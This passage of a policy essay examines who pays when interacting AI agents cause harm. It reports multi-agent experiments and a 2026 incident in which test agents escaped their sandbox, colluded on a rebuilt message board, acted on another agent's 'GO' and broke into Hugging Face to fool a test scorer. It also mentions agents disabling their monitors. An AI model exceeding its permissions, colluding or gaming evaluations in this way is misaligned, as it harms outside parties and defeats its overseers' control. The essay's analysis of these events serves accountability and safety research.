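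Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In one experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs, and they flooded it with automatic requests, each repeated up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. As with the extra antibiotic orders, a single agent doing this might have caused little trouble.

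Groups also often failed to use everything their members knew. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four received favoured the wrong option, and the facts that only one agent received favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right.

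Some of this research could make money. Anthropic asked 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview to search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and gave them a shared forum. The group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as many tokens, the units of text that a model produces. Around half of the group's finds were in parts of the software that the separate agents had no instructions to search. In the remaining parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so a security company would want to use both.

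Groups of up to 80 agents did worse when they had to build on one another's work. Anthropic gave them 12 hours to make a computer game, and every game was bad. Agents running the oldest models changed the same files and then abandoned many of the conflicting changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mostly by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked in the same files and got most of their changes accepted.

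Anthropic did this research though no law required it, and the experiments cover collusion and sabotage as well as failures that annoy paying customers. That counts against any strong version of Delaney and colleagues' argument. But every agent was a Claude model and Anthropic controlled the whole environment, so the experiments show how Claude treats copies of itself and are much weaker evidence about how it would treat a competitor's agent. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike, partly because they will come from different companies.

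### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents got past the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and around 700 of them took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions. The campaign lasted around four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems (Thubron, *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face*). The only customer content the agents reached was a set of test solutions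 in five datasets. They also used accounts on four other online services.

Outside investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any question in the test, but they worried that the scorer would notice they had cheated. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

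The attack depended heavily on interaction between agents. Agents posted useful discoveries, which hundreds of others could then use. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, but continued when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the agents' cooperation was collusion because OpenAI wanted them to work separately.

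OpenAI's own precautions had also failed. The company had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In late May, some staff had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When a related outage led to a security investigation in early July, the people in charge did not know how significant this activity was. They happened to erase the message board during repairs, then restarted the tests. By 8 July, the agents had built a new message board.

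### How OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

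On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details that its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were behind the break-in.

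For five days after its announcement, Hugging Face knew a lot about what the agents had done but could not tell from its own records who owned them, so it had nobody to hold responsible. It learned who owned them because OpenAI noticed something odd on its side, asked about it, and then admitted what it had learned. The verifiable identities that Srinivasan wants agents to carry might not have helped much, because agents breaking in with other people's login details have no reason to identify themselves.

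### Compensation, investigation and new research

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he demanded complete records of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing. OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July. Delangue was not suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). OpenAI did give Hugging Face access to a programme that provides OpenAI's models to security teams, and helped the company with its account of the attack.

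OpenAI also let outsiders examine many of the records. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes their statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

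In July OpenAI wrote that the models had carried out the attack to obtain the test's solutions. Investigators who read the agents' reasoning later found that tricking the scorer was the more common aim. The first account of the motive needed correcting even with one owner, good records and a cooperative company. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report also left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents.

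OpenAI wrote in August that the incident "should never have occurred". It had paused training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Staff should pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. OpenAI attributes these changes partly to the abilities of its next models, so the incident may not explain every change.

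Some of the promised research is about interaction between agents. OpenAI is building training tasks that teach models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them, and to keep to their original task when other agents try to talk them out of it. It is also rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

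OpenAI believes that the secret communication came from training in which agents hand parts of a job to one another. If so, a skill it wants to sell helped cause the break-in. According to Anderson, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs, through public code repositories, when the UK AI Security Institute tested the model.

### The lawsuits

Two parties other than Hugging Face have sued. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed its case in late September. It wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to explaining the incident to regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

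LASST argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). This should be fairly easy to establish in California, because AB 316 prevents a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST may find it harder to prove that it is entitled to sue over an attack on someone else.

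California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the risky practices. The complaint also says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

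The possible fines depend on how a court counts violations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the suit names two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both entities, the fines would total $400,000, a very small amount for OpenAI. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face, they would total $88 million. An order to change how OpenAI trains and tests its models could cost the company more than either amount.

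The company that owned these agents is known, but what it did may not have been a crime. Hacking is generally a crime only if someone does it knowingly, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Mishcon de Reya suggests that Britain's 1990 hacking law may not cover a company that carelessly releases a system that then breaks into computers.

### If five companies had owned the agents

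If five companies had each owned 140 of the 700 attacking agents, and the agents had met on a public website, Hugging Face would have needed all five companies to recognise their own agents and say so. A company whose agents mostly read messages and looked things up might have seen nothing alarming in its records. A company that did find something would have had to decide whether to come forward while the other four stayed silent.

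Blame would also have been much harder to divide if company A had owned the agent that hesitated and company B had owned the one that posted "GO". A could reasonably say that B's agent had manipulated A's. B could reasonably reply that its agent had only written a message, and that A should not have built an agent that follows orders from unknown sources. OpenAI owned both agents, so it did not need to decide who was to blame before fixing either fault.

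The investigators would have needed transcripts from all five companies. METR and Redwood could follow a conversation from one agent to the next because OpenAI had the transcripts from both sides. If one company had refused to share them, the investigators could have lost the messages that set off the most damaging step. Stopping the agents would also have been harder. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on the day of its security alert, but a single company could have stopped only its own 140 agents, and the other companies' agents could have kept using whatever those agents had already shared.

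Hugging Face might still have had a good legal claim. If all five companies had run such tests without monitoring, a court could have found them all careless and held them jointly and severally liable. But Hugging Face would first have had to identify at least one of them, and in the actual incident that happened largely by luck.

Each company would still have reason to do some of the research alone. Any of the five could train its own agents to ignore orders from strangers. Testing whether this worked on the other four companies' agents would take cooperation, and each company could hope that someone else would organise it. Each would also have found it easier to answer angry customers, because the other four had done the same thing.

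### Publicity, usefulness or fear of lawsuits

OpenAI made its August commitments before either lawsuit was filed. It may have expected to be sued, but a company concerned mainly with lawsuits would probably have published less. Hutchins said that if he had committed such a hack, his press release would have been written by lawyers rather than his marketing team. OpenAI published passages that would help a plaintiff, in which agents noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead.

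Bonta's complaint shows how published research can be used against the company that produced it, as Delaney and colleagues had warned. It cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, and a later OpenAI study finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted documents. If he is right, legal caution limited what OpenAI told the state but did not stop the company from doing the research.

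Publicity is a better explanation for OpenAI's openness. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so silence would have been risky, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) expected OpenAI's handling of the incident to affect the opening share price. Investors might doubt a company's report on itself, so the company has a reason to pay for an outside investigation.

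OpenAI probably chose to study how its agents treat one another more because the research is useful than to protect its reputation, since it could have just promised tighter security. It trains and sells systems in which agents share work, and customers will not want agents that obey any message they come across. The agents in the incident had also overloaded OpenAI's own systems and spent days on an attack that could not raise their scores. Usefulness does less to explain the pause in training, which delayed the company's most valuable work. Some people at OpenAI may have been frightened by the incident, which the company calls a "warning shot".

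Anthropic's experiments suggest that a company can have enough reason to start this kind of research without being sued or suffering a break-in on this scale. But Anthropic tested Claude with other copies of Claude, and OpenAI is retraining agents that misbehaved with one another on its own computers. Both companies already had all the records and would gain directly from better-behaved agents. A company studying how its agents behave with a competitor's would find it harder to get all the records and to benefit directly from the work.

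## Proposals for assigning responsibility and getting the research done

A company that thinks only about liability funds safety research when *q* × *s* × Δ*p* × *H* is greater than *c*. Most proposals for dealing with interacting agents try to raise *q*, the chance that the company has to pay for a loss, or *s*, its share of the loss. Others reduce *c*, the company's research costs, or require the research regardless of the company's expected liability. A useful test for each proposal is X's $300,000 study of how its purchasing agent handles other companies' prices, which would cut the chance of a $9 million loss from 10% to 5%.

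### Records at every handoff

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record whenever one agent hands work to another. The record would list the agent that acted, the instructions it received, its output and the company that built the agent. In the cocoa case, a court could see that Y's agent returned a weekly index price and that X's agent never requested the date of that price.

Such records raise *q* when the facts would otherwise be missing. Suppose negligence law applies, Y and Z have been careful, and the chocolate maker can prove its case against a careless X only 30% of the time. The study then saves X an expected $270,000, less than the study costs. If better records double the chance of proof, the saving rises to $540,000 and X funds the study. Records do less under strict liability with equal shares, because the study saves X only $150,000 even if the victim always wins. Records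 also don't determine how to divide a loss when everyone already knows what happened.

Agreeing on a format for records is easier than getting companies to keep them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls, but no general law requires companies to use them at handoffs between AI systems. A company that expects its records to be embarrassing also has a good reason not to keep any.

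Companies also have good reasons to keep their logs secret. The log of a handoff from Alice's assistant could contain her card number. X's log would reveal that its agent accepts any price within 2% of the going rate, and a seller who knew that would add 2% to every offer. Each company could keep its own records and give a third party only a digital fingerprint of them. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but if a court later orders disclosure, it can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered the records. The law would still need a penalty for failing to make records in the first place, such as the presumption of a defect in the EU's new product liability directive.

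Which system makes the record also matters. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga notes that agents have weakened their own monitors. He recommends relying on logs that are made by the system the agent acts on and kept out of the agent's reach. By that standard, Y's server log would be better evidence of what X's agent asked for than anything the agent wrote.

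### Verifiable identity

A log that names "price-finder-7" helps the chocolate maker only if somebody can connect the name to Y. The protocols agents use to communicate have begun to address this. In April 2025, Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different companies work together. Each agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents use the card to send that agent work. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added signed cards, which let an agent check cryptographically who issued a card, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). More than 150 organisations back A2A, and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to agents inside apps. In August 2026, A2A joined the foundation that hosts the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI applications to tools and data (Axios'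 *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026)).

A signature proves only that the holder of a particular key issued the card, so someone still has to link that key to a business the victim can sue.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the wider problem. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asking how organisations might identify agents and what information an agent's identity should include. The paper received more than 600 responses. Users often share their own passwords with agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that an agent's actions then look the same as the user's in every audit log, so investigators cannot tell which of them was responsible.

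In October, NIST published ten design principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). They call for each agent to have its own identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it, and for records that the agent cannot alter. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. A practice guide with worked examples is still to come. None of this is binding, but the law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and buyers demand.

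Giving agents identifiers raises *q* from roughly zero in cases where the victim otherwise couldn't tell who was responsible. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since a permanent identifier would let sellers track everything a person's agent buys. Number plates are a reasonable model, because the police can trace a plate to the car's owner but passers-by can't.

Agents that break into computers will not identify themselves, as the Hugging Face attack illustrates. A service can refuse large purchases and other risky actions from unidentified agents, but this works poorly on public websites. NIST's *Back to the Future* acknowledges that businesses have little or no control over the identity of consumers' agents, and may struggle to tell an agent from a human, especially when the agent uses its owner's password.

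### Naming a payer in advance

A legislature could decide beforehand who pays for a loss, instead of relying on better evidence to show who contributed to it. US law already does something similar for credit cards by limiting what a cardholder owes for unauthorised charges, regardless of who was careless. At a conference described in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that credit card rules currently provide the legal protection against agents' fraudulent online purchases.

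**The orchestrating agent's developer.** One of Srinivasan's options is to presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. In the cocoa case, that developer is X, whose agent brought in the other two. The chocolate maker would no longer have to work out which agent went wrong, and X's *q* and *s* would both rise. If X expected to pay the whole loss under strict liability, it would fund the study whenever *q* was above two-thirds. X would also want to keep good records and would insist that Y do the same, because X would need them to shift the blame.

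The presumption weakens Y's incentive unless X can recover money from Y afterwards. It also works only when there is an orchestrator. In the antibiotic shortage, three agents reacted to one another and none was in charge. Developers might also redesign their products so that no agent clearly delegates to another. A legislature could name a different default payer for those cases, but it would need a reason other than orchestration for choosing that payer.

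Haykel suggests instead applying a presumption against the developer when a victim shows that an agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice, and that this caused the injury. The developer could reply that it had complied or, if no standard existed, that it had maintained reasonable safeguards. This would work well for familiar kinds of failure, but there is little best practice for interactions between agents from different companies, so most of those cases would depend on what a judge considers reasonable.

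**The deployer.** A law could instead make each deployer liable for harm its agents cause to outsiders. The clinic may never learn who built the wholesaler's pricing agent, but it knows who the wholesaler is. This would raise the deployer's *q*. If deployers respond as American doctors seem to have done, they will pay more for safer products, which will give developers a reason to do the research.

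Deployers can choose their agents and limit what those agents may spend, but many cannot inspect or retrain them. The RISE Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would keep licensed professionals such as doctors or engineers responsible when the AI systems they use make errors, and would protect the developers from liability if they published details such as known failures and safeguards. Haykel objects that disclosure practices are too immature for professionals to rely on. The objection is stronger when agents interact, since a developer that has never tested its agent with a competitor's has nothing useful to disclose about how the two behave together.

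Deployer liability also doesn't help the chocolate maker, because the chocolate maker itself deployed X's agent. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, such a victim may recover nothing in a negligence claim if it was even 1% at fault.

IMDA's working group considered making a defined group of companies, such as the model's developer, the agent's provider and the deployer, jointly and strictly liable. The victim could claim from any of them, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves in contribution proceedings. Because those proceedings could take a long time, the law might name one company to pay first, chosen for its wealth or its closeness to the harm.

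This is very good for victims, who don't have to prove fault or work out how to divide the loss, but it may do little to encourage research. If X ends up paying a third of every loss whether or not it was careful, the study saves it at most $150,000. Some members of the group worried more generally that strict liability treats a company that invested in testing the same as one that did not.

Contribution based on fault would largely answer them. Suppose the victim is always paid, but a careless company must reimburse the careful ones in full. If Y and Z have been careful and X skips its study, X faces a 10% chance of owing $9 million, an expected cost of $900,000. If X does the study, all three are careful and split any loss equally, so X faces a 5% chance of owing $3 million, an expected cost of $150,000. The study saves X up to $750,000, and X funds it if *q* is above 0.4. A court still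 has to decide who was careful, but the dispute is now between companies that hold the records and can afford experts.

Members also worried that open-ended liability would scare companies away, so they discussed capping damages or limiting liability to one or two "hops" along the chain of agents. Both options have drawbacks. With a $2 million cap, for example, even a company that bore the whole loss would save only $100,000 from the study.

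### Insurance and compensation funds

None of these rules has much effect on a company with $200,000 in the bank. Compulsory insurance does, because Y must pay a premium even though it could never pay the bill itself. If Y needs cover for a $3 million share of a loss with a 10% chance of happening, the premium will be at least $300,000. Y saves $150,000 by doing its research if the insurer halves the premium for companies that do, but saves nothing if the insurer charges every price-search company the same.

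An insurer that covers X, Y and Z together has an incentive to fund X's study that none of the three has alone. The study would reduce the insurer's expected payments by $450,000, so the insurer could sensibly pay for the study if it could keep enough of the saving before competition lowered its premiums.

Insurers would first have to know how big the risk is. Haykel identifies the lack of data on agent failures as a critical bottleneck, and suggests federal incident reporting and trials in narrow areas such as financial agents. Interacting agents are also harder to insure because thousands of copies of one model may make the same mistake at once, and an insurer that priced them as separate risks could go bankrupt. High premiums could also drive small developers out of business, including careful ones.

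A compensation fund collects a levy from companies and pays anyone who can show a covered type of loss, without deciding who was to blame. The American vaccine injury programme, which works this way, has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. The clinic could claim from a similar fund without knowing which agents had emptied the warehouse, or even which companies had deployed them.

Haykel warns that pooled funds may lead companies to underinvest in safety research, and the arithmetic supports him. Suppose 100 companies pay equal levies. X's study reduces expected losses by $450,000, but the saving goes to the fund, and X's own levy falls by only a hundredth of that, or $4,500. Even if the study protected 50 customers, X would save only $225,000 and would not pay for it. In the model, *q* no longer matters and *s* has fallen to 1%. If the levy is fixed regardless of claims, X saves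 nothing. The fund could therefore compensate every victim in full while each company relied on others to make agents safer.

Charging companies with bad records more would restore some of the incentive, but the fund would then have to establish whose agents caused each loss, which is the problem it was created to avoid. One compromise is the US oil spill fund, which pays victims promptly when the polluter cannot or will not pay, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. Another option is to let the fund spend part of the levy on research. Like the insurer, it would gain $450,000 from a $300,000 study, so its managers would have an incentive to fund the study even though X does not.

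If membership is voluntary, the safest companies may leave to avoid paying for everyone else's accidents. A compulsory levy prevents this, but it is somewhat unfair to those companies.

### Required testing

A legislature could bar X from selling its agent until X has tested it with other companies' agents. X would then treat *c* as part of the cost of entering the market, and *q* would hardly matter. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits or evaluations before release, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam's *United States*.

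The weak point is the lack of an agreed test. A regulator could start by keeping a collection of counterpart agents, some careless and some hostile, and running every new purchasing agent against them. It would need to keep some of them secret so that developers could not train their agents specifically to pass. NIST launched a comparable programme for individual models in July, which tests them on data withheld from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A collection of 50 agents would expose a purchasing agent that accepts a six-day-old price, although it would not represent everything that X's agent might meet.

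California's SB 813, another 2025 proposal, would have private organisations certify developers and would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Haykel points out that the certifiers would depend on developers for income and might compete by being lenient, and that a good audit could be out of date within months. The defence also lowers *q*, so a certified company has less reason to do research beyond what the certificate requires. One way to limit this effect is to apply the defence only to lawsuits from customers who chose the product, so that the clinic, which didn't choose it, could still sue.

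### Investigation without blame

In aviation, investigating a crash is separate from deciding who pays for it. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and publishes its findings. Federal law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, though courts can still hear the facts its investigators gathered. Every airline and manufacturer learns from the report without paying for it, so in the model *c* is close to zero for them.

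A similar board for AI agents would need the power to demand records from several companies at once. METR and Redwood had OpenAI's cooperation when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but a board could not count on every company to cooperate.

The board would also have to hear about accidents in time. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies issued ten practices for handling agents that escape their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices include notifying the government, but they are voluntary. They are also aimed mainly at organisations that train or test such agents, as TechRadar's contributor complains. He says that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

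Companies may still hold back, since facts that help an investigator also help a plaintiff. Keeping the facts secret as well would encourage openness but leave victims with less evidence than they have now. Aviation's compromise seems about right for large accidents. No board could investigate millions of bad grocery orders, so it would need to set a threshold for investigations or look for patterns in reports of small failures.

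### Protecting companies that disclose hazards

In the earlier example of a study that produces damaging evidence, X did not fund the study because the report would guarantee that X had to pay for any loss. If the law kept the report out of court, the study would not raise *q*, so it would save X $360,000 and X would fund it.

This protection would be easy to abuse. X could put every awkward fact into a "safety report" and then claim that nobody may use it. To prevent this, a law could protect only the analysis that X promptly sends to a regulator and to the other affected companies, and still let the victim see the underlying logs. American aviation has a related scheme for individuals. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a database run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime.

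If nobody could trace the loss to X anyway, X had little to gain from the study and little to fear from the report, so protection would not give it an incentive to do the research.

### Public and charitable money

Governments and charities can pay for the research. Under strict liability with equal shares and a *q* of one-half, the study saves X $75,000, so a grant of a little over $225,000 would persuade X to go ahead. The public would gain, because the study prevents $450,000 of expected losses.

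The Cooperative AI Foundation, the charity most directly concerned with interacting agents, started with a philanthropic commitment of $15 million, enough to pay for 50 studies the size of X's. Governments have more money. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and in 2025 the institute and partners from several countries launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. But these programmes cover many kinds of AI risk, so only part of the money can go to research on failures between companies' agents.

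Funding does not by itself give outside researchers access to companies' records of how agents interact in real use. Companies may also delay work they would have funded themselves because they hope for a grant. Funders can reduce both problems by paying only for work whose results everyone can use, and by giving companies grants only if they share records with outside researchers.

### Why competitors hesitate to test together

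If X, Y and Z split the cost of one joint study, *c* falls enough to make the research worthwhile at a one-third share, provided *q* is above two-thirds. Joint testing is also the most direct way to learn how the three agents behave together.

Antitrust law makes companies cautious about testing their agents together. Suppose two developers jointly test pricing agents built for two different wholesalers. Each developer may learn how the other's agent responds to a price cut, which is what a seller would need to know to keep prices high without an agreement. If the developers also promise not to release an agent until it passes, a court might treat that promise as an agreement to limit output. A standard that only large companies can afford to meet could also shut out small competitors.

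The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies that do joint research some protection from US antitrust law. Courts weigh the benefits of a joint project against its harm to competition, and companies that notify the government in advance face lower damages. But according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the act only partly protects companies that agree to slow development. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

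On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of customers nationwide, alleging an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work didn't need to wait for one.

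According to a longer version of the same report (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to companies slowing down collectively, but not to a company slowing down by itself. That distinction favours joint testing, as long as each company decides alone what to do with the results.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes AI companies' request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson then said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that companies ask the department to review specific plans in advance through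 its existing procedure. It also cites a 2014 government statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether companies that coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons need special protection. One answer it offered them was that existing principles can recognise genuine safety cooperation, so no exemption is needed. The experts also considered whether regulators should give clearer guidance.

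Guidance seems enough for most joint testing, which is much more like exchanging technical warnings than agreeing to slow down. A neutral laboratory could run both companies' agents together and report the hazards without revealing either company's pricing rules. But guidance does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, so a cautious company may still prefer to test alone, particularly if the research was barely worth funding.

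### Which proposals fit which setting

The proposals differ in how much they rely on somebody being in charge. In a federated setting, a marketplace operator can impose several of them as conditions of entry without a new law. In the open setting, most need legislation, and some also need cooperation between countries.

| Proposal | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff records | The owner can keep them alone | The operator can require them | Need a law and a common format |
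| Verifiable identity | Rarely needed | The operator can register every agent | Most needed, and hardest for consumers' agents |
| Presumption against the orchestrating agent's developer | Helps if an outside vendor supplied the agent | Works where one agent delegates to others | Fails where agents meet as equals |
| Deployer liability | Fits well | Protects outsiders | Works if the victim can identify a deployer |
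| Joint and several liability with contribution | Matters only between owner and vendors | Fits well, especially with shared records | Works once the victim finds one company that can pay |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Useful if the owner has few assets | The operator can demand proof of cover | Hard to price and enforce |
| Compensation fund | Weakens an incentive that already works | The operator can collect the levy | Helps victims who can identify nobody |
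| Required multi-agent testing | The owner can test the whole group | The operator can host the tests | Can cover only a sample of possible partners |
| Blame-free investigation | Needs one company's records | The operator can supply shared records | Needs power over several companies |
| Protection for disclosure | Helps if the owner fears lawsuits | Lets participants warn one another | Little use if nobody can trace the harm |
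| Public or charitable funding | Least needed | Can pay for shared tests | Most needed |
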